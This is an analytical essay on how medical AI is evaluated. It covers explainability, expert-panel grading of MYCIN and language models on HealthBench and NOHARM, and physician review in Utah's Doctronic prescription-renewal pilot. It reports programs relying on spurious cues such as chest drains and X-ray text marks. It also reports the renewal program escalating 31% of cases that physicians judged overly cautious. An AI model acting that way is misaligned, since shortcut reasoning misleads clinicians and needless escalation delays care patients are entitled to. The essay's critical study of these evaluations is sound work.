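A scanner gives the doctor a picture to interpret, while a diagnostic program gives her a conclusion. Theunissen and Browning (2022) note in *Putting explainable AI in context* that machine learning often functions as a second opinion, and treat this as one reason it raises problems that other medical technology does not.

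The third comparison is with doctors' own intuition. London describes clinical judgement as the work of a neural network in the clinician's head that other people often can't examine. Abgrall and colleagues cite decisions to admit patients to intensive care, which often involve intuition or implicit bias. The explanations people give afterwards may also not reflect how they made their decisions. It would therefore be unfair to reject a program merely because its decisions can't be explained any better than a doctor's.

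But this is no reason to trust the program. Doctors earn trust through years of supervised training, certification and peer oversight, and trust in a program needs some other basis. A program's errors can also spread further, because a program that misses small lung collapses will miss them at every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor with the same weakness misses them only in her own patients, and a colleague may notice. But programs are much easier to test than people, as London notes. A clinic could have a program read 30,000 X-rays twice, once with the chest drains erased, but could not ask a radiologist to do the same.

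### Correlations that stop working

Critics of the accuracy view object that the correlations a program learns can fail when conditions change. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Its developers had not selected the variables in advance, and one strong predictor of death was a visit from a priest. The predictor works while priests mainly visit the dying. If the hospital began offering every patient a visit, the model could predict deaths that would not happen.

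A program can use the effects of a disease as well as its causes, but it needs signs that will stay connected to the disease wherever the clinic uses the program. Both the visible edge of a collapsed lung and the chest drain used to treat it are effects of the collapse. The edge is the better sign because it follows from anatomy and appears wherever the collapse is large enough to see, while the drain's presence depends on whether the hospital takes its X-rays before or after treatment.

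Those who think accuracy is enough can reply that repeated testing at several hospitals will catch many unstable correlations. But testing in use often catches them only after conditions have changed and the program has begun to make mistakes. A hospital that knows its program uses priests' visits can retest it as soon as the chaplains change their routine. Inspecting the program is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because it shows which changes to watch for.

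Both sides also cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their deaths. A hospital that used this ranking to decide who needed intensive care could have denied it to asthma patients who depended on it. London replies that the ranking correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision that nobody had tested. He is right, but a high accuracy score on the hospital's records would not have revealed the danger. Doctors were suspicious of the ranking because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

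In a 2025 interview with UW News, Chanwoo Kim, Soham Gadgil and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington made a broader case for transparency. They asked developers to be open about their data, training and testing, and to use methods that clarify how a program reaches its outputs. Lee's main example was the COVID-19 programs that she and DeGrave had found to fail in new hospitals. Outside testing was enough to show the failure, but her group also found that the programs relied on text marks in the corners of the X-rays. This explained the failure and showed developers what to fix.

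Gadgil added that many developers have little incentive to be transparent, because a good benchmark score is usually enough to get a program adopted. Kim wanted clinicians to understand programs well enough to explain the mechanism to patients. The COVID-19 example supports this demand less, because researchers found the text marks with specialised techniques that few clinicians could apply to a patient's X-ray.

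### Programs that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals should not have to choose between accuracy and understanding. In a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, she reasons that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model and make the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. She prefers models that are interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few weights.

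An explanation can be wrong in some cases and still be useful. Holm gives the example of the ideal gas law, which helps people understand gases even though it simplifies how they behave. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at high pressure, whereas a doctor looking at a heat map rarely knows for which patients it misrepresents the program.

Rudin also denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. According to Blackman and Veerapen, the argument is that many powerful models do well on benchmarks by overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the benchmark data, and that a more constrained model should perform more consistently. Abgrall and colleagues report that the difference in performance is often minimal for structured medical data, such as tables of laboratory values. Chest X-rays are harder because the input is a grid of pixels, none of which has a medical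 meaning by itself. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, cite image programs that they say achieved satisfactory accuracy and explainability, so the problem may not be permanent.

Developers can settle this disagreement case by case by building a readable model and an opaque one and testing both on the same patients. If the readable model does as well, London's warning about less accurate programs doesn't apply, and there is little reason to buy the opaque one. If the readable model misses ten more cancers in every thousand, a hospital would need a very good reason to prefer it.

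A readable model still needs testing. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explainability in programs that support clinical decisions, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause when an explanation makes it look plausible.

### What post hoc explanations can still do

Hatherley and colleagues (2026) accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a program does, but argue that clinicians can still benefit from them. They cite an experiment in which radiologists used a program to help find lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who also saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the program's output, and were more likely to follow the program when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

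These results concern how well people work with a program, so they are evidence for using explanations at the bedside, but they don't show that a doctor can use heat maps to decide whether to approve the program. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which explanations increased automation bias or made the team less accurate, and they call for more research into when explanations help. They suggest safeguards, such as making the doctor record her own judgement or wait thirty seconds before seeing the program's recommendation.

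Ghassemi sees a use for explanations too. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks, recommends them for auditing and monitoring programs to find flaws and biases. An auditor can compare explanations across thousands of cases and test any pattern she finds, while a doctor with one patient has one heat map and little time. Ghassemi therefore disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues mainly about individual decisions. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* says researchers should test separately whether an explanation is faithful, whether users understand it and whether patients benefit. The radiology experiment instead measured the accuracy of the radiologists' decisions.

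### Reasons for patients and information about developers

Some arguments for explanation have little to do with checking whether a program is right. Holm asks what a doctor should tell a patient with breast cancer if an opaque program recommends removing both breasts. The patient wants to know why this would be better than the alternatives, and "the program is very accurate" is a poor answer. Holm accepts that accuracy may be enough in some cases, but not when doctor and patient have to decide together.

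Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable output doesn't determine what a doctor should do. If a program detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby, one doctor may try to keep the baby safe by giving antibiotics at once, and another by waiting for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. But they think the doctor needs to explain the treatments and their consequences, not the program's calculation. This seems right for Holm's patient too, since survival rates and side effects for each operation would help her more than a list of the weights in a network.

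Rueda and colleagues make a stronger case about scarce resources. If a program helps decide who receives a donated liver, a patient who is passed over can ask whether the decision was fair, and the hospital can't answer by citing the program's average accuracy. A diagnosis is different because it doesn't normally take anything away from another patient.

Theunissen and Browning think doctors need information that neither accuracy scores nor post hoc explanations provide. They propose "institutional explanations", which describe the choices people made when they designed and introduced a program: what it is for, which patients supplied the training data, how the developers worked with its future users, how they measured accuracy, and who will audit it later. Their example is Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Its developers trained it on well-lit, centred, high-quality photographs,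 and it was about 90% accurate. In the field, many photographs were blurred, dark or off centre. The program often couldn't read them and became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. An account of the training photographs would have given a clinic with poor lighting a reason to test the program on its own images before using it.

Such an account does not require anyone to understand the network, and a doctor can use it without technical training. Theunissen and Browning describe a skin cancer program whose developers trained it mainly on light-skinned people. A doctor who knows this has good reason to be careful when using the program on dark-skinned patients, even if she knows nothing about its parameters.

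The weakness of the proposal is that much of the information comes from the company selling the program. A company can consult doctors, follow good procedures and still produce a program that relies on chest drains. Statements about its values or commitment to safety would not reveal the problem, but more specific facts might, especially if the clinic can check them. If the company selling the pneumothorax program had disclosed that most of its training X-rays of collapsed lungs were taken after treatment, a doctor could have asked what else was visible in them.

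## Expert panels that graded programs' advice, from MYCIN to language models

A clinic that doubts a vendor's account of its program can ask outside specialists to grade the program's advice. The developers of MYCIN arranged such reviews three times in the 1970s. MYCIN was a rule-based program built at Stanford. A doctor answered about 50 or 60 questions about a patient with a serious infection, and the program identified the likely organisms and recommended drugs.

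### Reviewers who knew they were grading a computer

*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes all three studies. In the earliest, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford read printouts of MYCIN's advice on 15 cases of bacteraemia, an infection of the blood. They judged the recommended drugs and the conclusions behind them: whether the patient needed treatment, which of the organisms found were significant, and what those organisms were. Their approval rate was just under 75%. The developers thought this was low for an expert program, but they did not know what rate a human expert would get.

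For the next study, MYCIN's developers refined its rules and recruited ten specialists, five from Stanford and five from elsewhere, to assess how it diagnosed and treated bacteraemia. This time the specialists read the charts of the 15 patients up to the point of treatment. Some took more than a year to return the forms. Approval was again about 75%.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, give two reasons why this result was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer, and they disagreed with one another about the best treatment for each patient. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". He may have been right, but he might not have said it about a colleague who had read the same chart. Because the specialists disagreed, the developers couldn't tell whether a 75% score meant that MYCIN was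 wrong about a quarter of the time or that its treatments were sound and the specialists had different preferences.

### The blinded meningitis study

The third study tested MYCIN on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from hospital records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Treatment was prescribed from the same written summaries, which stopped before treatment began, by MYCIN and eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment the hospital's doctors had given was the tenth prescription for each case.

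Eight specialists from other institutions then graded the prescriptions, which Yu and colleagues had put in random order and a standard format. The graders didn't know who had written each one, or that a computer had written any. They were asked to record their own choice of treatment and then mark each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

The graders rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 judgements (65%). The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. The differences among the ten prescribers were larger than chance would readily explain, but MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two judgements. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, at least on ten hard cases, but it is weak evidence that MYCIN was better.

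Blinding stopped the graders from holding a computer to a different standard. The study doesn't show how much difference this made, because the disease, the cases and most of the judges had also changed since the earlier study. Including human prescribers for comparison helped at least as much in interpreting the score. The developers had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinic used it. In the meningitis study, a majority of the graders (five or more of the eight) approved MYCIN's choice in seven cases out of ten. No faculty member's choices received majority approval in more than five cases.

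### What a score of 65% means

Two graders picked at random agreed 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. *The Problem of Evaluation* counts a prescription as undecided if three to five of the eight graders accepted it. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 were undecided, and coin tosses would have produced about 71.

Disagreement this large limits how high any score can be. A later analysis of the same data treated each grader's own choice of treatment as another prescription and found that the other graders accepted it 70% of the time on average. The experts therefore rejected each other's choices about 30% of the time and MYCIN's 35% of the time, so MYCIN's score should not be read as a 35% error rate. The 70% may be a little high, because graders could look at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own.

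The developers found no simple cause for the disagreement. It wasn't concentrated in a few cases or a few prescribers, and differences in how strict the graders were didn't explain it. Some of it came from graders being inconsistent. In 15 judgements a grader rejected a treatment identical to his own, and in 22 a grader gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. Some graders may also have been reacting to the doses, which they were instructed to ignore.

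### What MYCIN's rules added to the scores

The meningitis study was an output review because the graders saw only prescriptions. They could not have noticed a correct drug chosen for a bad reason. But MYCIN's rules were readable, and a doctor using the program could display them. If she typed WHY when MYCIN asked for a fact, it showed the rule that would use the fact. Typing WHY again showed the rule that would use that rule's conclusion. Typing HOW showed the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion.

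MYCIN's readable rules let readers predict what the program would do for patients outside the sample. One of the ten patients had purpura, a rash of purple spots that points to meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues could tell from the rules that MYCIN would have treated the patient for that disease even without the rash, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid results. An acceptability score doesn't include that information. Readable rules also help a developer find what to correct when a conclusion is wrong, whereas a panel's rejection shows only that something needs correcting.

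According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, another chapter by the developers, a MYCIN rule could link a finding directly to a conclusion and leave out the medical steps in between. A doctor could therefore see which rule the program had used but often couldn't find out why anyone should believe it. The developers checked the rule set for gaps and contradictions, found this insufficient, and concluded that the best test was to run the program on cases. They also intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, so nobody learned whether its advice helped patients.

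### Physicians who marked language models for HealthBench

Panels for language models face a harder task because they must grade several paragraphs of advice instead of a short list of drugs. One solution is to have physicians write the grading criteria and a second model apply them. OpenAI did this in HealthBench, a 2025 test built on 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by models. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the 48,562 criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks whether a response meets each one.

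OpenAI also had physicians mark some responses themselves, using 34 criteria for critical behaviour such as referring emergencies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation and a response, then recorded whether the response met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas do not report whether the physicians knew the source of each response.

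Two physicians graded the same item in 94% of cases, and overall the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. That is well below the MYCIN graders' 41%, but the raw figure makes the physicians' agreement look stronger than it was, because they marked 77% of the items as met. Two people who each marked "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in only 35% of cases, which is still more often than the physicians did.

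As with MYCIN, differences in how strictly physicians mark explain little of the variation in marks, here 2.4%. Missing information matters more. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, and in 13% of other cases. They disagreed no more often about questions that medicine has not settled than about questions with no uncertainty. Better case descriptions should therefore help, although missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician marked the same item twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians marking inconsistently.

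In HealthBench, a response that omits something on the list of criteria doesn't earn the points for it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar test in Chinese, describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning points earned elsewhere can make up for the loss. A response could leave out an urgent referral and still score well by being clear and thorough about everything else. The Chinese test has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten. This minimum catches very incomplete answers, but one that lacks only the urgent referral would still pass.

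### NOHARM and the advice that isn't there

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, designed a test that counts omissions directly. They started from 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford about real patients, and altered details to protect the patients' identities. They used eight language models to generate possible actions for each case, both sensible and harmful, which physicians merged into a list of 4,249. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action without seeing each other's ratings, on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm).

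The panel rated actions before any program under test had answered, so no rater could favour or punish a particular program. Wu and colleagues report that the raters agreed on 95.5% of the actions. This figure isn't comparable with the 59% for MYCIN, because it counts three ratings as agreement if they fall within three adjacent points, and it leaves out actions in the uncertain middle of the scale. For example, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, which the scoring weights as 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues partly corrected for this by treating a harm as severe only if all three raters did.

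Researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. Giving no advice at all would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

Doctors who review a sample of answers can easily miss omissions, because an incomplete answer can look complete and they have to work out for themselves what it should have contained. A review that finds no omissions is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The NOHARM panel avoided this problem by having a list of actions before there were any answers to read, though the list may lack actions that all eight models overlooked.

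The omission count also depends on what one expects from an answer. Many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. The figures apply to a doctor who follows the answer as a complete plan, and would overstate the danger for one who treats it as one opinion among several.

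Wu and colleagues also used the contrastive testing described earlier, which no panel of readers could do. Specialists picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, which showed that irrelevant details were influencing the advice.

As in the MYCIN evaluation, people did the same task as the programs. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with help from GPT-5.4 and some without. Those with access to the model scored higher than those without, but lower than many AI systems working alone, and they often left out good suggestions from the model. The physicians' scores help readers interpret the models' scores, although the physicians may not have thought it their job to list every piece of follow-up advice.

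### Checking a model that grades other models

Wu and colleagues used a language model to match each answer to the list of actions. To check the model, they compared its decisions with 1,410 made by three physicians and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.804 between the model and the physicians, and was 0.784 among the physicians. For HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

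These checks support using a model as a substitute marker, but they don't test the marking scheme. If the panel rated a harmful drug as appropriate, a model that applied the scheme faithfully would give credit to every program that recommended the drug, and its kappa would still be excellent.

The grader's task also matters. NOHARM's grader has a narrow task, deciding whether a text recommends a particular action. Broader judgements are less stable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on automated harm ratings, cites a finding by Nasser that language models agreed barely more than chance when they gave answers absolute scores. Human graders may have the same difficulty. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared a medical AI system with primary care physicians and another model in consultations with actors. When a second actor repeated a scenario, the ranking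 of the three was more consistent on specific checklist items than on several of the general ratings. But graders can disagree even on narrow criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used three strong models from different companies to regrade HealthBench answers one criterion at a time, and their verdicts varied.

### When acceptable advice is wrong

All of these panels measured whether clinicians found advice acceptable. MYCIN's developers said openly that they counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. They chose this standard because a patient can die despite the best treatment or recover despite a bad one, and a laboratory may eventually find an organism so rare that no sensible doctor would have treated for it.

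But the meningitis study included a second measure. The organism was eventually identified in each case, so Yu and colleagues could count how often a prescription failed to cover a treatable organism.

| Prescriber | Judged acceptable | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 |
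| Lowest-rated faculty member | 42.5% | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

Of the faculty members, the graders gave the highest rating to one who missed an infection and the lowest to one who missed none. The drugs MYCIN recommended covered the organism even in the three cases where it did not win a majority. In those cases it recommended penicillin alone, while many graders wanted a second drug or a different combination.

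The graders may have been right. They judged each prescription as a decision made before anyone knew the organism, and a second drug can be a sensible precaution even if it later proves unnecessary. Coverage is also too easy to achieve by prescribing more drugs. The hospital's own doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. For choosing a treatment under uncertainty, expert opinion may be a better measure than coverage. A diagnosis is different because it can often be checked against a reference standard.

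When a panel's opinion replaces such a test, the panel's disagreements carry over into the program's score. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation that if expert labels are only 70% reproducible, a program's concordance with them could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Suppose a program and a second panel each agree with the first panel on 70% of yes-or-no cases. The program agrees with the second panel every time if both disagree with the first panel on the same cases, but only 40% of the time if they disagree with it on different cases. The same caution applies to the concordance figures of Doctronic, the company in Utah's test of prescription renewal.

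More agreement among the experts would not solve the problem if they shared a mistake. In the meningitis study, five of the nine human prescribers, including two of the faculty specialists, failed to treat one patient's tuberculosis, but MYCIN treated it. If those five had been the panel, they might well have marked MYCIN's prescription as unacceptable.

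## Utah's test of automated prescription renewal

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a program made by the company Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions. This requires judgement similar to that used in diagnosis, because a patient's condition may have changed since a doctor chose the drug. State and federal laws don't technically allow software to make that decision. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That left the state and the company to decide how to check the program. They chose to have physicians review its decisions and to count how often the physicians agreed.

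### What the state and the company signed

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The program looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the request to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

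The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures the company must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the program approves; concordance rate; share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
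| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

In the first two phases, reviewers assess whether the decision was appropriate, whether the program took an accurate drug history, how well it screened for drug interactions, and the quality of its questions about symptoms and its clinical reasoning. This is broader than reviewing outputs alone because the physicians also judge the conversation and the program's reasons, but the program produced or collected everything they read.

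The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the state could cancel the pilot if the program missed its safety benchmarks. But the agreement lists what to measure without setting passing scores, so a concordance rate of 80% would not have missed any benchmark in it. None of the phase 1 measures counts harm to patients. The company must report any harm it learns of, and phase 3 includes a yearly review of clinical outcomes. However, the agreement lasted only 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, so that review could easily come too late.

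By phase 3, most renewals would reach patients without a physician reading them. Suppose the program makes a serious error in one renewal out of 500. If physicians read 10% of renewals, their sample will include, on average, one of every ten such errors that reach patients, or one per 5,000 renewals. If they read 5%, it will include one of every 20, or one per 10,000 renewals. A language model would still review every conversation, and pharmacists, who can see that a program issued the renewal, could still refer it to a Doctronic physician.

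### How many cases phase 1 covers

The agreement sets the limit for phase 1 at the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and gives no number per class of drug, so the signed requirement is 250 patients in total. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, also describes it as 250 patients in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* put it at the first 250 prescriptions in each class. Doctronic may have told reporters about a stricter rule of its own, since Axios describes the review of each class as the company's requirement.

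The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. The agreement sorts about 190 drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 renewals per class would mean more than 2,000 in total. With only 250 patients across all classes, perhaps ten would be taking a blood thinner. Ten correct renewals would be weak evidence that the program handles those drugs safely.

Sources also conflict about phase 2. About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in phase 2. The agreement requires physicians to review all decisions for the phase's 1,000 patients. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce still described phase 2 as a period of review soon after each prescription, and mentioned random sampling only for phase 3. The state may have relaxed the plan since then, which the agreement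 allows it to do in writing, or the later report may have confused the two phases. If the change is real, physicians will review the cases of about 100 of the 1,000 patients. Finding no errors would then support an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, instead of 0.3%.

The condition for leaving phase 1 is also stricter in the state's letter than in the agreement. Under the agreement, it depends only on the number of patients, whereas the letter says the program must show consistent safety before phase 2 can begin.

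### The 500 urgent-care cases

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites an earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The program's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. Experts then reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged that the program did better in 36.1% of them. The proposal doesn't give the share in which they preferred the clinician, so the rest could be ties or cases where the clinician did better.

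These percentages mean that the program and the clinician gave different diagnoses in about 95 cases but different plans in only four, so in at least 91 cases their plans matched even though their diagnoses didn't. This is often harmless, because doctors treat many coughs the same way whatever virus is responsible. But it also means that in urgent care, a program can match a clinician's plan without identifying the illness.

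Urgent care is also a different task from renewal. A patient with a new sore throat can describe her symptoms, but a patient who has taken a blood pressure drug for three years may feel well even though her kidneys are failing. The study therefore gives little evidence about renewals. Yet a spokesperson for the state's commerce department told Axios that the program's "prescription recommendations" had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. If she meant this study, as seems likely, she presented agreement about urgent-care plans as agreement about prescriptions.

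### The first five months

Utah published results from phase 1 in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Fierce Healthcare adds that a second physician reviewed those 9%, and that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

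The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Program's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Physician agreed | 193 |
| | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with the program in 848 of 1,000 cases, or 85%. The 97% figure excludes escalations and counts a second opinion on the renewals. Excluding escalations is reasonable when assessing safety, because an unnecessary escalation sends the patient to a physician, while a wrong renewal gives her a drug she should no longer take.

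Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. If physicians reviewed 100 renewals and three remained unapproved, the upper limit on the rate of such cases would be about 8%. If they reviewed 1,000 and 30 remained unapproved, it would be about 4%. The pilot was still in phase 1 when the results came out. Under the agreement, that would mean fewer than 250 patients, but the state may have kept the program in phase 1 after it passed that number.

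### A second reading only for disagreements

The second physician read only the renewals that the first had not approved. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it, because the second physician can only change a disagreement to an agreement. The 91% of renewals that the first physician approved did not get a second reading, which might have found problems.

Suppose that the first physician approves a fraction a of the renewals and the second approves a fraction b of the rest. The final agreement rate is then

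a + (1 − a) × b

With a = 0.91 and a final rate of 0.97, b is 0.06/0.09, or about two-thirds. A second reviewer who ignored the patients' records and approved a random two-thirds of the renewals they reviewed would have produced the same 97%.

Suppose that a second physician had read every renewal without knowing the first one's verdict. If the two were equally strict, and only the first objected in six renewals out of 100, there should be about six others in which only the second objected.

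| | Second physician approves | Second physician wants more information |
|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 85 | 6 |
| First physician wants more information | 6 | 3 |

At least one physician approves 97 renewals out of 100, the first approves 91, and both approve 85. The state could report the 97 and the 91, but it would need a second reading of the approved renewals to measure the 85. The real number could be higher or lower, because the second physician may have been more lenient than the first or may have known that a colleague had objected.

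The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, claims that reviewers in the pilot agreed with the program as often as they agreed with one another. In the table, the two physicians agree on 88 renewals out of 100, and each agrees with the program on 91, so the claim is plausible. But having a second physician review only the renewals on which the first disagreed with the program can't test it. Physicians are most likely to differ on those cases, and in the table they agree on only about a third of them.

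None of these figures is an error rate. When one physician wants a kidney test and another would renew without it, a vote doesn't establish who is right. Getting the test result would at least show whether it changes the decision. If the company got such results for all the disputed renewals and a random sample of the undisputed ones, the state could estimate how often the program renews a drug it should not.

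### What the reviewing physicians could not see

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, according to Fierce Healthcare. They knew they were judging their employer's product, unlike the blinded outside specialists who graded MYCIN's meningitis treatments. They weren't necessarily lenient, since in phase 1 they were authorising real prescriptions and asked for more information in 9% of the recommended renewals. But readers of the results can't separate the program's accuracy from any tendency of company physicians to approve what it recommends.

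The company can also use the finding that the program was too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. In the table of 1,000 requests, the aim would be to renew the 87 that were escalated unnecessarily while still escalating the 193 that were escalated with good reason. Any new setting would probably renew some of both. The phase 1 results would not show how many, because they come from the more cautious version, which sent all 280 to a physician. According to TechTarget, the state's office wrote that it was not rushing to make the program less cautious.

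Reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the program had gathered. If the program never asked a patient on a blood thinner whether her stools had turned black, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer would see no mention of bleeding in the record. An attentive physician might notice the missing question, which may explain some of the requests for more information. But the physician can't notice a fact that the patient never mentioned and the program had no means to find. One objection published by Drug Topics (2026) is that the program, unlike a pharmacist, can't take the blood pressure of a patient who wants to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

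In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether the program should have to obtain each patient's electronic health record. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received. A health record can also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy, and notes from a hospital visit at which a doctor stopped the drug. After such a visit, the prescription may still look active in Surescripts. Unless the patient mentions the change, the program will recommend renewal, the reviewer will probably agree, and the case will count towards the concordance rate.

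The Office replied to its critics that ordinary renewals are often made with no better information. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they don't have, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill from their own files. The Office conceded that in some of these settings an examination or a conversation makes up for the missing record, and that missing information matters most in chronic disease care, which the program was built for.

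The Office considered allowing the program to renew a drug only after it obtained the patient's record or arranged a free telehealth visit. It decided against this because many patients, including an estimated 22% of adults in Utah, have no regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of those options and record their reasons if they decline. This is a defensible choice about access, since a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug she needs. But comparing the program with ordinary practice doesn't make the review a better test of the program. A physician who renews drugs from a queue may lack the same information and make the same mistakes, and agreement between the physician and the program wouldn't reveal them.

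The Office also argued that a record would add little because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the end of the same memorandum, where the Office proposed that patients should have current laboratory values on file if they take apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, and a recent blood test if they take the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs were on the list. For the three clot-preventing drugs, the Office also proposed a fixed set of questions about bruising, blood in the urine, recent procedures and other signs of risk, with any positive answer going to a physician. These changes directly address the problem of the unasked question, and they came from clinical experts and public criticism rather than from the concordance rate.

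### The dispute over suspending the pilot

On 20 April, before the state published its results, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the program was in use. The members objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and benefit, so a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed.

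The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal, and it invited the Board to examine the concordance rates as they came in. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that patients were in danger in April, but not to the worry about phase 3, when most renewals will go out without a physician's review. Even in phase 1, review protects patients only from errors that physicians can detect. Any others would reach patients in every phase and wouldn't show up in the concordance rate.

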